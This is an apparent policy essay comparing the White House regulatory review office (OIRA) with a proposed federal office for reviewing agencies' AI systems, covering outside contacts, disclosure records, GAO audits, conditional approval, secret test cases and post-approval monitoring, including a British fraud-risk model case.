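The Center for Progressive Reform proposed that OIRA stop meeting with outsiders during review and talk only to agency staff. This is appealing for rules, because outsiders can already comment to the agency. But people affected by an AI system may have had no such chance. Under a ban, the system's supplier could still talk to the agency every day, and the agency could repeat the supplier's arguments to the review office. A complete ban could therefore leave the people affected worse off than allowing outside meetings would.

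A better rule would ban private conversations but allow written questions. For example, reviewers could ask a supplier why its model performs badly on rare disabilities, and put the question and answer in the file. If the answer contained a real trade secret, the office could publish a summary.

The rule should also cover contacts before submission. Sunstein says OIRA usually waited until an agency had submitted a regulation before it met outsiders, while Steinzor and her co-authors reported earlier meetings. If the AI office stopped meeting suppliers only once a file arrived, they would come before then.

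### Notice and a public advocate

A public list of pending reviews would in practice give suppliers more notice than claimants, because most claimants would not read it. The office could require the agency to notify legal aid offices, disability organizations and other groups that deal with the people affected. The notice should reach them before reviewers settle the test plan, because they may know which cases cause trouble. Legal aid lawyers might know, for instance, that claimants with a rare illness often have incomplete medical records. For a fraud detection system, the notice could describe the purpose and the people affected without revealing what triggers a flag.

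Many of these groups could not afford to evaluate a technical file, so notice would work better if it came with funding. Haeder and Yackee's results give some support to this idea, because their estimates leave open the possibility that public interest groups are effective when they attend meetings. If so, their main disadvantage is that they attend so rarely.

Sunstein explains that OIRA consults the Office of Advocacy, an independent office within the Small Business Administration, on rules that particularly affect small businesses. A similar office could represent people subject to agencies' AI systems, with access to the test results and the right to ask for more tests. A staff of five would cost about $1.35 million a year at OIRA's 2023 cost per employee.

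The advocate would sometimes have to choose between the interests of the people it represented. Some claimants would accept a few more errors to get a decision in days, while others, especially those in the group with the higher error rate, would not. The office should still hear from those groups directly. If the president could dismiss the advocate at will, a supplier with friends in the White House might also be able to silence it.

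### Moving between the office and its suppliers

OIRA's tradition of choosing administrators with few industry ties is only a custom, and it doesn't cover other staff. An AI office would need rules for its reviewers too. Reviewers who come from a supplier could stay out of reviews of its products for a few years. This would cause little disruption in an office of 30 reviewers, because if six had come from the same company, the other 24 could still handle its systems. In an office of eight, the only two reviewers who understood medical AI might both have come from that company, leaving nobody with that expertise to review its medical systems.

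Rules for reviewers who leave are harder to design. A two-year ban on working for any AI company would deter many of the best applicants. If a few companies supply most agencies, even a narrower ban, limited to suppliers whose systems a reviewer had examined, could soon cover all of those companies. The office could instead let former reviewers take these jobs but bar them from dealing with the office on their new employer's behalf. This would stop them from using friendships with former colleagues to help their employer, though a reviewer could still go easy on a supplier in the hope of being hired.

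Outsiders could check for such favors only if they knew who the reviewers were. ProPublica reported that OIRA did not disclose the names and credentials of any staff except its two most senior officials, and did not respond to repeated requests about their backgrounds. An AI office could publish each reviewer's recent employers and where reviewers go to work after they leave.

### Audit rights in contracts

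A right to inspect what suppliers sell would reduce dependence on them most directly. The office could refuse to review a system unless the contract let the government run its own tests, see records of errors and get notice before the supplier changed the model. The contract should also let the office publish the test results, so that a supplier could not keep bad ones secret.

Reviewers would need test cases that the supplier had never seen. If the supplier knew the 1,000 disability claims in the test, it could adjust the system to get those right without improving its performance on others. The office would have to replace the cases regularly and run them where the supplier could not record them, which may be difficult when the model runs only on the supplier's own computers.

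A central office would have more bargaining power than a single agency. A supplier might tell a small agency that no other customer has these rights, but if it refused the central office, it would lose access to every high-impact use in the government. This threat is credible only if agencies can do without the supplier, so contracts should also let them take their data and records to a competitor. Agencies would need to get these terms before signing, because a supplier has much less reason to agree once thousands of staff rely on its system.

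## What the public can see of a review

Anyone who wants to know how OIRA changed a rule depends on records that OIRA and the submitting agency release. Executive Order 12866 requires several kinds of disclosure, as GAO sets out:

- During a review, OIRA must publish the rule's status. OIRA's online list gives the agency, title, stage, date of arrival and any legal deadline.
- OIRA's public log must cover letters and calls from people outside the executive branch, as well as the meetings described earlier.
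- Once the agency has published the rule, or announced that it won't, OIRA must release all documents that the two exchanged during the review.
- After publication, the agency must release what it sent to OIRA. It must also identify the substantive changes since submission "in a complete, clear, and simple manner" and say which ones OIRA suggested.

The order sets no date for the disclosures that follow publication. If they come promptly, people commenting on a proposed rule can respond to OIRA's changes, but for a final rule the agency has already made its decision. When OIRA returns a rule, it must explain in writing which part of the order it relied on. Neither OIRA nor the agency has to explain a withdrawal.

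### What auditors found in the files

GAO has checked several times whether these records exist. Its 1998 report *Regulatory Reform* covered 122 rules and found that agencies had complete public records of the changes for only about a quarter of them. For 59 percent, nothing available to the public showed whether OIRA had suggested any changes, though for some of those rules it may have suggested none.

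GAO's *Rulemaking* (2003) examined 71 rules that had changed during review, from nine health, safety and environmental agencies and offices. Agencies had clearly identified every substantive change in 23 of the 51 rules where they had to, and every change OIRA suggested in 28 of 45. Three offices, including the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and EPA's Office of Water, had clear records for every rule that needed them, so the duty could be met. The Federal Aviation Administration had no clear records. OSHA had records but kept them with its lawyers so they would stay out of the official rulemaking record if someone sued.

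By 2009 all the agencies that GAO examined had some record of OIRA's reviews. The public files showed who had asked for the changes in four of the eight rules with substantive changes. The files were also hard to find. When auditors searched the government's rulemaking website by title and identification number, they found only one of four FDA rules and one of four EPA rules. The file for one FDA rule, on dietary supplements, contained 62 marked-up documents. The audit covered only 12 rules, too few to show a trend, and the website may work better now.

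The audits of 2003, 2009 and 2014 led to 14 recommendations to OMB about disclosure in OIRA's reviews, and OMB has carried out two. One produced the clearer meeting log mentioned earlier. To carry out the other, OMB told OIRA's staff in 2015 to explain why they considered a rule significant, especially when the agency disagreed. The 2014 audit had found that 72 percent of 109 significant rules contained no explanation of why they were significant. GAO also wanted agencies to give the reason in the rule itself. OMB says it encourages this, but as of August 2024 GAO was still waiting for evidence.

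In 2003, OIRA's administrator replied that GAO had not shown a need to change what he called an "unprecedented" level of transparency. OMB said that GAO's 2009 recommendations had merit, but by July 2014 it had acted on none of them, according to GAO. OMB has been more receptive on other subjects. By 2016 it had carried out 9 of 25 recommendations from seven GAO reports on rulemaking, which implies that it carried out about 7 of the 11 that did not concern OIRA's reviews. Across the government, agencies and Congress fully addressed 71 percent of GAO's recommendations between 2011 and March 2025, according to POGO's *OMB's Latest Attempt to Sideline GAO*.

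### How a change can leave no trace

Suppose OIRA wants EPA to give power plants two more years to comply with the pollution rule described earlier. If OIRA's staff ask for this during informal review, EPA can put the later date in the draft before formally submitting it. OIRA interprets the duty to identify changes as covering only those made during formal review, so it could then clear the rule as "consistent with no change".

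If a desk officer asks EPA for a change by email during the formal review, OIRA interprets the order as not requiring it to release the email. It discloses only documents exchanged by branch chiefs and more senior staff, although GAO found that most exchanges happen below that level. A request by telephone produces no document. EPA should still identify the change as OIRA's, but some offices count only changes to the regulation's text as substantive, so EPA might leave out a change to the explanation or the cost estimates.

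The idea could also have come from the Department of Energy or another White House office. OIRA's log would not show this, because it covers only people outside the executive branch. OIRA's database would record the rule as "consistent with change", the same label it uses when an agency corrects a legal citation.

Even the date of submission can be misleading. According to a former EPA official cited in *Presidential Influence over Agency Rulemaking Through Regulatory Review* (Ketcham-Colwill, 2014), EPA sent OIRA a notice about coal waste in March 2012, but OIRA did not list it as under review until April 2013.

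Ketcham-Colwill also argues that withdrawals have largely replaced return letters. OIRA issued nine return letters between January 2003 and June 2013, while agencies withdrew eight rules in the first half of 2013 alone. Some withdrawals are harmless, though. Of the five that GAO examined in 2003, only one was at OIRA's request, and OIRA eventually cleared all five rules. But outsiders can't tell whether a withdrawal is routine or a disguised rejection.

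### Should political reasons be public?

The legal scholar Nina Mendelson argues that when political reasons shape a rule, the government should state them openly. Presidents justify their control over agencies partly by saying that they answer to voters, but voters cannot judge an intervention they never hear about. Sunstein and others argue that officials need confidentiality to give candid advice. Sunstein says much of this advice comes from career specialists in other departments. An energy official might tell EPA privately that its figures look wrong, but hesitate if a company could later quote the remark in a lawsuit.

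There is little direct evidence on whether disclosure makes officials less candid. OIRA warned GAO that disclosing changes from informal review could have a "chilling effect", but some agencies were already disclosing them and GAO saw no sign of one. This is weak reassurance, because those agencies had volunteered and advice that officials withhold leaves no record. President Carter's reviewers commented in public, but the Congressional Research Service notes that their role was mainly advisory, so their comments mattered less than OIRA's do.

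Mendelson's proposal might also reveal less than she hopes. In 2011 the public learned that President Obama had asked EPA to drop a new ozone standard, and could hold him responsible, but Ketcham-Colwill treats this as an exception. An agency that admits to a political reason may help its opponents in court, especially if the statute requires it to decide on scientific grounds. OSHA's handling of its records suggests that agencies worry about this. If officials had to give reasons, they might put a technical reason in writing and mention the political one by telephone.

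Disclosure can also help reviewers defend themselves. EPA's Office of Water once proposed a rule on the cooling water that power plants take in, with estimated costs of $610 million a year and benefits of $890 million. OIRA recommended a more flexible approach with costs of $280 million and benefits of $735 million. The electric industry had asked OIRA for something similar, so the change could easily have looked like a favor. From the figures in the file, readers can see a respectable reason for it, since net benefits rose from $280 million to $455 million. They can also see that the public gave up $155 million a year in benefits.

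The best compromise is to publish decisions and keep preliminary opinions private. If a reviewer asks for a change and the agency makes it, the public should learn what changed, which office asked and why. An analyst's first impression of a draft, or a suggestion the agency rejected, can stay confidential. GAO similarly accepted that officials should be able to discuss regulatory matters in general without documenting every conversation. Officials could still invent an acceptable reason for a change, but the public would know which office gave it.

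### What an AI review would have to protect

A draft rule becomes public when the agency issues it, so OIRA's confidentiality mostly protects the earlier discussion. An AI office would also hold material that has to stay secret after the system is deployed.

Some of this would belong to suppliers, such as source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and details of the training data. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Suppliers may also try to keep error rates secret, but their claim to secrecy is much weaker there, because an error rate in a benefits system describes how the government treats people who apply for help. The contract terms proposed earlier would prevent this dispute by giving the office the right to publish test results.

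The office would also have to keep its test cases secret from suppliers, because even a partial leak could hide a failure. Suppose a system wrongly denies 11 percent of claims from a group, and the office tests it on 1,000 claims from that group. If 600 of the claims have leaked and the supplier has adjusted the system to get them all right, it will make about 44 errors on the other 400. Its measured error rate will be 4.4 percent, low enough to pass a 5 percent limit, but its error rate on new claims will still be 11 percent. The office can safely publish how it chose the cases, how many it used and what the results were. It can also publish the cases themselves after it stops using them.

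The office would need to make similar distinctions for security reasons. It could publish how many honest claimants a fraud detection system flags without helping people evade the system. But if the system flags every claim above a certain amount, publishing that amount would help people stay just below it. The office could keep an exploitable weakness secret until the agency had fixed it, with a deadline to prevent indefinite secrecy.

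Privacy is harder to reconcile with publication. If only three people in a state have a certain illness and the published test results show that the system denied all three, their neighbors may learn something private. The office could combine small groups or leave out the smallest numbers. It might then have to leave out a second figure so that nobody could work out the first by subtraction. But the system may serve people with rare conditions worst, and these precautions would hide that from the public. Somebody outside the agency and the office therefore needs to see the full results.

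### Three levels of access

The office could give the public a short record, auditors and legislators a fuller file, and courts and challengers protected access to the evidence they need. The deadlines below are suggestions:

| Who gets access | What they see | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A docket entry with the agency, supplier, purpose, people affected and date of first contact | Two working days after the office first receives any material |
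| The public | A log of contacts with outsiders, with any written questions and answers | Five working days after each contact |
| The public | A summary of the test results, requested changes, decision and reasons | On the day of the decision, and ten working days before use begins |
| GAO and inspectors general | The whole file, including staff emails and test cases | Throughout the review |
| Congressional committees | The same file, with live test cases and suppliers' secrets available only in a secure room | Ten working days after the decision |
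| A person affected by a decision | The system's version, its output and the information it used about them | With the notice of the decision |
| Courts, hearing officers and the challenger's lawyers and experts | Relevant tests and supplier documents, under an order restricting their use | Fifteen working days after a court or hearing officer orders it |

The office has to publish the public summary before the agency starts using the system, because there is no comment period in which outsiders could catch a mistake. In the disability example, the ten-day wait would lead to about 100 wrongful denials that the new system would have prevented. Agencies could often avoid this harm by using the time to install the system and train staff. In an emergency, the office could allow immediate use if, on the same day, it published the summary and its reason for skipping the wait.

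Caputo distinguishes between understanding a decision and knowing who is responsible for it, and the summary should provide for both. It would give each group's error rates and the comparison with human staff, and name the officials at the agency and the office who approved the system. For each change, reviewers would fill in a short form within two working days, stating what changed, why, and whether the request came from the office, another agency, the White House or the supplier. This would apply even to requests made by telephone or before formal submission.

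Agencies have often neglected their disclosure duties under Executive Order 12866, and an OIRA official told GAO that OIRA did not check compliance for each rule. The AI office could avoid this by having clearance take effect only once the summary is online. Withdrawals would also need a published reason. A supplier that wanted to keep a passage secret would have to mark it and explain what harm publication would do. The office would decide whether to withhold it, and the public version would describe the kind of information removed.

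The fuller file would let auditors check whether the summary was honest. Caputo expects AI to make large government records much less work to examine, which could help with a file like FDA's 62 marked-up documents. But AI could not recover a phone call that nobody wrote down. A president might also claim executive privilege, the power to withhold confidential advice from Congress. A statute requiring the office to share its files would strengthen the committees' position, though it might not end such disputes.

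Protected access matters most to someone who has lost a benefit and needs to show why the system was wrong. It would let the claimant's lawyer have an independent expert test the system without publishing the supplier's secrets. Judges and hearing officers should both be able to order this access, since many claimants never reach court. The order should also let the expert report any flaw to the review office and GAO, so that the next claimant's lawyer doesn't have to find it again.

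## What reviewers can order and how much they change

An OIRA review usually ends in one of four ways. OIRA clears the rule as submitted, clears it with changes or returns it to the agency, or the agency withdraws it. Figures from the Congressional Research Service and Ballotpedia show the percentage of reviews that ended each way in five selected years:

| Year | Cleared with changes | Cleared unchanged | Withdrawn | Returned |
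|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 37 | 53 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 2001 | 46 | 28 | 22 | 2.6 |
| 2010 | 79 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| 2024 | 88 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2025 | 72 | 5 | 19 | 0 |

The remaining reviews ended for other reasons, such as a legal deadline. Withdrawals jump when a new president takes office because agencies withdraw the previous administration's drafts. Of the 86 withdrawals in 2025, 71 came in January.

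OIRA almost never returns a rule. Ballotpedia's tables list more than 4,300 reviews from January 2017 to January 2026 and no returns. The share of rules cleared with changes has roughly doubled since 1994, but OIRA may not have become more demanding, because that category also includes agencies' own corrections.

### How a dispute reaches the president

If the Department of Energy wants a later compliance date in EPA's power plant rule and EPA's staff refuse, OIRA arranges a discussion between assistant secretaries or officials of similar rank. Sunstein calls this "elevation". If they can't agree, the dispute goes to deputy secretaries and OIRA's administrator, and in very rare cases to the heads of the departments. President Obama personally settled the 2011 dispute over ozone and told Sunstein to return EPA's rule. As of Sunstein's 2013 account, that was OIRA's only return letter under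 Obama.

Katzen (2007) says in *A Reality Check on an Empirical Study* that agency heads, too, can take a matter to the Oval Office if they think White House aides have misread the president.

Most disputes end well before that, and OIRA seldom has to formally refuse a rule to get its way. Review typically continues until the officials involved find a solution, so an agency in a hurry has a reason to give in. Another reason is that OMB also examines the agency's budget. An agency may legally publish a rule that OIRA has returned, but its head works for the president and would rarely want to.

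Occasional refusals can strengthen these pressures. John Graham, who became OIRA's administrator in July 2001, called return letters the office's "ultimate weapon" and sent 21 in eight months. He warned that agencies consulting OIRA only at the last minute were "rolling the dice". Between March 2002 and January 2008, OIRA returned only seven rules. Its officials said agencies were submitting better work. Agencies may also have been settling OIRA's objections informally before submitting anything.

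### How much OIRA changes

In a 2003 study, GAO examined 85 rules from nine health, safety and environmental agencies and offices. All had been changed during review, returned or withdrawn between July 2001 and June 2002. GAO found that OIRA had significantly affected 25 of them, or 29 percent.

In 17 of those cases, OIRA suggested changes to a rule's scope, impact or estimated costs and benefits. Fourteen of these rules came from EPA's air and water offices. At OIRA's suggestion, for example, EPA took manganese off a list of hazardous wastes and dropped some types of engine from an emissions rule. OIRA also returned seven rules because of their analysis or poor coordination between agencies, and asked an agency to withdraw one.

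Most of the other changes were small. Of the 71 rules that OIRA had cleared with changes, 20 contained only minor edits from OIRA, such as spelling corrections, or none. For another 34, the most important changes OIRA suggested were additions to the explanatory text and requests for public comment.

The figure of 29 percent doesn't apply to all rules. GAO left out rules that OIRA cleared unchanged, which were a third of that year's reviews, and it studied the period when Graham was sending most of those return letters. Both choices would make OIRA look more powerful than usual. But the figure may also miss some of OIRA's influence, because GAO could find little trace of informal review and some agencies said they did not propose provisions they expected OIRA to oppose.

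### Which way the changes go

For *Inside the Administrative State*, Bressman and Vandenbergh (2006) interviewed 30 of the 34 surviving officials who had held Senate-confirmed policy posts at EPA under George H. W. Bush and Clinton. Of the 28 who answered the questions about OIRA's aims in reviewing EPA rules, 25 said it never or rarely sought changes that would increase protection of health and the environment, and 21 said it often or always sought changes that would reduce that protection. Appointees of the two presidents gave similar answers.

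The officials gave less clear answers about who had the most influence. When OIRA and other White House offices worked on the same rule, eight officials thought OIRA mattered more, ten chose the other offices, and ten chose neither. Bressman and Vandenbergh concluded that OIRA often played a secondary role on the biggest issues. They based this on the officials' comments, since a gap of two people shows very little.

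Katzen, who ran OIRA for much of the period, objected that EPA was unusual because it attracted people committed to its mission and had an ally in the White House, the Council on Environmental Quality. Katzen added that EPA's political appointees handled only a fraction of the agency's dealings with OIRA and were bound to resent suggestions from OIRA's civil servants. Katzen also argued that it was reasonable for OIRA to look for savings, since EPA already promoted the benefits of its rules. Neither Katzen nor Vandenbergh, who had been chief of staff to EPA's administrator under Clinton, was neutral.

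Katzen is right that the survey provides little information about other agencies. For EPA, though, GAO's documents support the officials' account. The significant changes OIRA suggested generally reduced a rule's burden and, in some cases, its expected benefits.

*When US presidents push for regulatory reform*, a later study by Haeder and Yackee, covers more agencies. It examines almost 1,500 final rules that OIRA reviewed between 2005 and 2011, under George W. Bush and Obama. Rules from liberal agencies changed more often and more heavily, whatever the president's politics. If OIRA enforced the president's politics, rules should have changed most when the agency and the president disagreed. According to The Regulatory Review's *Does Presidential Ideology Influence OIRA Review?*, Haeder and Yackee want more research before anyone generalizes from these results.

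As in their lobbying study, the amount of change doesn't show whether a rule became weaker. Agencies such as EPA write rules that affect many other departments, and those departments may have more comments on them. The result is therefore consistent with both a bias against regulation and ordinary coordination.

### Change and improvement

A large change can make a rule worse. According to ProPublica, a 2008 OIRA review deleted a provision to protect plants from ozone, although EPA's scientific advisers had unanimously supported stronger protection. A count of changed rules would not distinguish this deletion from the correction of a serious mistake.

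Sunstein says that review generally improves rules but does not say by how much. The Congressional Research Service describes one study of the period before 1993 that tried to measure the improvement. That study concluded that OIRA had blocked some inefficient rules but did not seem to have made many of the others more cost-effective.

To settle the question, someone would have to estimate the costs and benefits of each rule as the agency submitted it and again as OIRA cleared it. Agencies often don't produce good estimates for even one version. An AI office could more easily compare the submitted and approved versions of a system, by running both on the same test cases.

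### Two insiders

Lisa Heinzerling was a senior official in 2009 and 2010 at the EPA, an agency whose rules OIRA reviews. She describes the process very differently from Sunstein, who worked at OIRA.

Sunstein describes OIRA as a convener that passes on other offices' comments, including some it disagrees with. The Justice Department might warn that a rule would lose in court, or the Council of Economic Advisers might question a cost estimate. Agencies can reject the suggestions but often accept them gladly. In this account, reviews usually run long because specialists are still working on a hard problem.

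In *20 Years of 12866*, Heinzerling (2013) describes the White House as the dominant force in rulemaking. Heinzerling told ProPublica that OIRA's staff "really do a line-by-line edit", and has called the distribution of decision-making authority "ad hoc and chaotic", as quoted by Freeman (2013) in *Lisa Heinzerling Reflects on OIRA-EPA Relationship*. In *Who Will Run the EPA*, Heinzerling also objects on legal grounds that most environmental statutes give decisions to EPA's administrator, but Obama's approach in effect made OMB's director the administrator's boss.

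Sunstein and Heinzerling may disagree partly because they saw different rules. Sunstein dealt with hundreds of rules a year from across the government, many of them routine. Heinzerling dealt with the EPA's rules, and environmental rules are "especially hard hit" by review, according to an abstract reproduced in Administrative Law Matters' *Keeping a Close Eye on the Tsar*.

Their accounts can also be reconciled. If a rule can't leave OIRA until the Department of Energy is satisfied, EPA can lose control of the rule even when OIRA is only passing on comments. Sunstein is probably right that many of the comments come from other departments, and Heinzerling is probably right that they are hard to refuse. An AI office would have the same power over agencies if it held up a system until every other department was satisfied. It could avoid this by treating other departments' comments as advice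 and making only its own conditions binding.

### Approving the government's forms

OIRA has stronger formal power over forms and surveys, because the Paperwork Reduction Act lets it forbid an agency to use them. Each approval lasts at most three years, and an agency that skips the process cannot penalize people for failing to respond.

OIRA refuses very few requests, and more than 10,000 approvals are in force. According to the Congressional Research Service, OIRA has generally handled between 4,000 and 6,000 requests a year. At 5,000 a year, its 58 staff could spend about two and a half working days of staff time on each request if they did nothing else, but they also review rules, so the real figure must be much lower. In 1983, GAO concluded that the new work on rules had already harmed OIRA's work on paperwork.

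OIRA therefore rarely refuses anything, whether or not it has the legal power to. The refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is powerful or even paying attention.

### Rubber stamp or deterrent

A low refusal rate may mean that reviewers approve whatever agencies submit, or that agencies prepare so carefully for review that reviewers find little to refuse.

For rules, the first explanation doesn't fit GAO's findings, because a rubber stamp would not have significantly affected 25 of 85 rules. There is also some evidence of deterrence. EPA officials told Bressman and Vandenbergh that White House involvement led them to gather scientific evidence and defend their proposals better. Katzen considers this one of the main benefits of having OIRA.

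But the deterrent seems to be limited. Agencies' economic analyses remained poor after decades of review. Acs and Cameron found that heavily reviewed agencies did not start detectably fewer large rules. They did find that agencies started fewer small rules under George W. Bush, but attributed that drop to his appointments within the agencies. Deterrence can also do harm, since fear of OIRA might keep an agency from proposing a good provision.

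The evidence doesn't settle how much review changes agencies' forms. The threat of refusal may keep agencies from asking pointless questions, but reviewers have so little time for each request that they could easily miss a bad one. An AI office with a few reviewers and hundreds of systems to review would be in much the same position.

### What power an AI office needs

If the office could only give advice, agencies could ignore it. GAO can only make recommendations, and OMB has carried out two of the 14 that GAO made on disclosure in OIRA's reviews.

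A duty to answer would be a little stronger. The agency would have to reply in writing to each concern before using the system, but could then go ahead. This would suit matters of judgment, such as whether a denial letter is clear enough. It would be too weak to prevent serious harm, because an agency could reply that it considers an 11 percent error rate acceptable.

Conditional approval would let the office fix part of a system without rejecting all of it. In the disability example, the system does much better than staff on the first group of 90,000 claims but worse on the second group of 10,000. The office could allow the system for the first group and require staff to keep deciding claims from the second:

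| Decision | Wrongful denials, first group | Wrongful denials, second group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the system | 3,600 | 600 | 4,200 |
| Approve it for everyone | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Approve it for the first group only | 900 | 600 | 1,500 |

The condition leads to fewer wrongful denials than either approval or refusal. The agency would have to recognize claims from the second group when they arrived, and it would miss some. But even if it sent a tenth of that group's claims to the system by mistake, total wrongful denials would rise only to about 1,550.

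Some agencies might agree to a condition and be unable to meet it. Bednar (2025), in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, studied more than 5,000 rulemakings from three presidencies and found that agencies with less expertise and experience were less likely to finish them. Strong presidential control did not solve the problem. A review office could order an agency to retrain a model when nobody at the agency knew how. The office should ask who will do the work before it accepts a promise to do it later. It should let the agency use the model only after the agency has met any condition that protects people from serious harm.

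A time-limited pilot, like the trial suggested earlier for overdue reviews, would also help when the office lacks evidence. If the agency had tested only 50 claims from the second group, it could run the system on 500 more, again with staff checking every denial. If the system wrongly denied 55 of them, its true error rate would probably be between 8 and 14 percent, clearly above a 5 percent limit. Permission should expire automatically on a fixed date. Otherwise the agency could keep the pilot running until staff depended on it and nobody wanted to switch it off.

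The office would also need the power to stop an agency from using a system, or agencies could treat its conditions as advice. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) similarly calls for an independent body with regulatory authority to decide when there is enough evidence for police to use general-purpose AI responsibly. It cites as models national AI safety institutes and the EU's AI Act, which requires a conformity assessment for high-risk police systems. These examples show that governments can set up expert bodies and require checks before use, but not that binding powers lead to better decisions.

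Refusing a system can also cause harm. In the disability example, refusal would leave 2,700 more wrongful denials in place than conditional approval would. The office should therefore refuse only when a system fails the outer limit, the agency rejects a necessary condition, or no condition would make the system safe enough.

Agency heads would appeal some refusals, as they do with rules. Whoever decided the appeal could reasonably accept a risk that the office would not, but should have to publish the reasons and leave the test results unchanged.

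### The legal basis for stopping a system

OMB cites the AI in Government Act of 2020, the Advancing American AI Act and a January 2025 executive order as the legal basis for telling agencies to stop using non-compliant high-impact AI. The 2020 act directs OMB to give agencies guidance on AI and requires them to publish plans for following it.

Neither statute appears to expressly empower OMB to shut down a particular system, so the instruction depends heavily on the president's authority over executive agencies. That authority has supported OIRA's review of rules since 1981. But each agency judges its own compliance, so one that wrongly thinks it has met the safeguards will see no reason to stop.

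A president could issue an executive order requiring central clearance before use, but a later president could revoke it. A statute would last longer, and it could include a protection like the one the public has against unapproved forms. If an agency used an uncleared system to deny someone a benefit, the denial would have no effect until a person had decided the claim from scratch. Claimants' lawyers would then have a strong reason to check for clearance, so the office would not have to find every violation itself.

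### How to detect a rubber stamp

The office could test its reviewers by working with an agency to plant a serious fault in each of 20 real files, such as removing a group from the test data. Reviewers would not know which files had been altered. If they caught 18 of the 20, the office could be fairly confident that it detects most faults of that kind. If they caught only six, its low refusal rate would be much more worrying, because it might reflect missed faults.

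Planted faults show only whether reviewers catch problems that somebody thought to plant. A second team should therefore review a random sample of approved systems without seeing the first team's decision. The teams could share blind spots, so outside experts should do some of these reviews.

The office should also publish how much systems improve between submission and approval. It could run both versions on the same test cases and report the number of wrongful denials per 10,000 claims for each. If approved systems were no better than submitted ones, either the agencies had done excellent work before submission or the reviewers had added nothing.

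To tell these apart, the office could randomly assign systems of moderate risk to a full review or a short check, and tell the agencies which to expect before they prepared their files. It would then run the same tests on every first submission. If the systems facing a full review made clearly fewer errors, the prospect of review would be improving them, even if the office never refused one.

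## Checks after approval

OIRA's review ends when the agency publishes the rule. The impact analysis has predicted what the rule will cost and achieve, but OIRA has no fixed date for checking whether the prediction was right. Every administration from Carter's to Obama's ordered agencies to review existing rules in some way, as Aldy found in *Learning from Experience* (2014), a report for the Administrative Conference.

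President Obama made the most sustained attempt to check rules after approval. Executive Order 13563, of January 2011, required agencies to write plans for periodically reviewing their significant rules to decide whether to change, expand or repeal them. A second order, in 2012, required them to report their progress twice a year. OIRA's administrator also told agencies to write new rules so that their results could be measured later.

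### What agencies found when they looked back

By August 2013, 22 agencies had planned more than 650 reviews and finished 246 of them, according to GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2014). More than 90 percent of the finished reviews led to changes in a rule's text, and some changes were clearly useful. EPA, for instance, stopped requiring gasoline pumps to capture fuel vapor because newer cars did the same job, and expected this to save $87 million a year.

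Agencies quantified the savings in only 38 of the 246 cases, and those figures were new forecasts. Aldy found that the vast majority of progress reports contained no formal estimate of what a rule had cost or achieved.

Over the whole program, agencies completed about 800 reviews while issuing 21,991 rules, according to Brookings' *Assessing regulatory retrospective review under the Obama administration*, which called this a modest success. Of the rules that came out of the program, 14 percent were major, compared with 2 percent of all rules. Agencies might have written some of them anyway. Of 25 final rules that Aldy traced to agencies' review lists, 11 did not mention the program. Similarly, five agencies told GAO in 2021 that they would probably have made the selected changes without President Trump's first-term orders to cut regulation.

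Agencies mostly ignored the instruction to plan ahead. Aldy examined 134 major rules from OMB's 2013 and 2014 reports to Congress. Miller (2015), in a paper also called *Learning from Experience*, examined 22 rules that agencies proposed in 2014. None of the rules in either study included a plan for checking its results.

One obstacle to reviewing rules after they take effect is a lack of staff. Seven of nine agencies told GAO that other work took priority. It may also be too late to collect the data ten years after a rule takes effect. Even good data can mislead without a comparison group. Aldy points out that if an agency issued a rule in 2009 and several of the firms it covered had closed by the end of 2010, the cause could be either the rule or the recession. The agency that wrote a rule also usually reviews it, and has little to gain from finding that it failed.

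The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regularly compares its rules with their results, while the Environmental Protection Agency rarely does, according to *Regulatory policy*, a study of the two agencies. Aldy notes that the highway agency already collects data that make such comparisons easier.

Existing comparisons of forecasts with outcomes disagree about how forecasts go wrong. In 2005 OMB examined 47 rules and found that agencies tended to overestimate the ratio of benefits to costs. The economist Winston Harrington revised and extended OMB's sample and found the opposite. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, made 34 comparisons and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits.

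Better evidence seems unlikely to appear soon. The October 2025 memo that reduced the analysis of repeals also encouraged agencies to justify them with legal arguments, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Plan needs a regulatory plan* reports that OMB's latest report to Congress on costs and benefits is an incomplete draft for fiscal year 2023.

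### A system that did well in its pilot

An AI review office would need to keep checking systems after approving them, because the model and the incoming cases can both change. People also adapt to a system. Claimants' lawyers may learn which phrases get claims approved, and staff who checked every recommendation in the first month may check hardly any after a year. A system that began as one source of advice could then become the main basis for decisions without any change to its software.

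Approved systems can also end up being used for new tasks. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* points out that a general-purpose model can be given a new task just by writing a prompt, and that test results from one setting provide little evidence of how it will perform in another. OMB's definition of a significant modification includes a change of purpose, but someone at the agency has to notice the change.

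A British case shows that a system can perform much worse in use than in a trial. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a risk model to choose which housing benefit claims local councils should check. In the pilot, 64 percent of the claims the model marked as high risk involved fraud or error. DWP used this result to justify applying the model to all housing benefit claimants, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). Between 2020 and 2023, the share was about a third, according to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. More than 200,000 people with legitimate claims went through checks, The Guardian reported, and officials spent about £4.4 million on checks that saved no money.

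If those 200,000 people were two thirds of everyone checked, about 300,000 people were checked in total. At the pilot's success rate, about 108,000 of the 300,000 would have had legitimate claims, so the shortfall from that rate accounts for roughly 92,000 unnecessary checks. A check was less harmful than wrongly losing the benefit, but the household still had to prove its entitlement again.

The model may not have deteriorated. Runnymede Borough Council's *Housing benefit accuracy* says that from October 2020 councils would share a list of the 400,000 cases with the highest risk scores in the country. If the pilot used a shorter list, the longer one would have included cases with lower scores, and a smaller share of its cases would have contained errors even if the model was equally good. The pandemic may also have changed claimants' circumstances in ways the model's training data did not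 cover.

Whatever the cause, simple monitoring could have revealed the problem quickly. If the true rate had still been 64 percent, 100 completed checks would almost never have found fewer than 50 incorrect claims. DWP evidently had the results, but it released them only after a campaign group made a freedom of information request.

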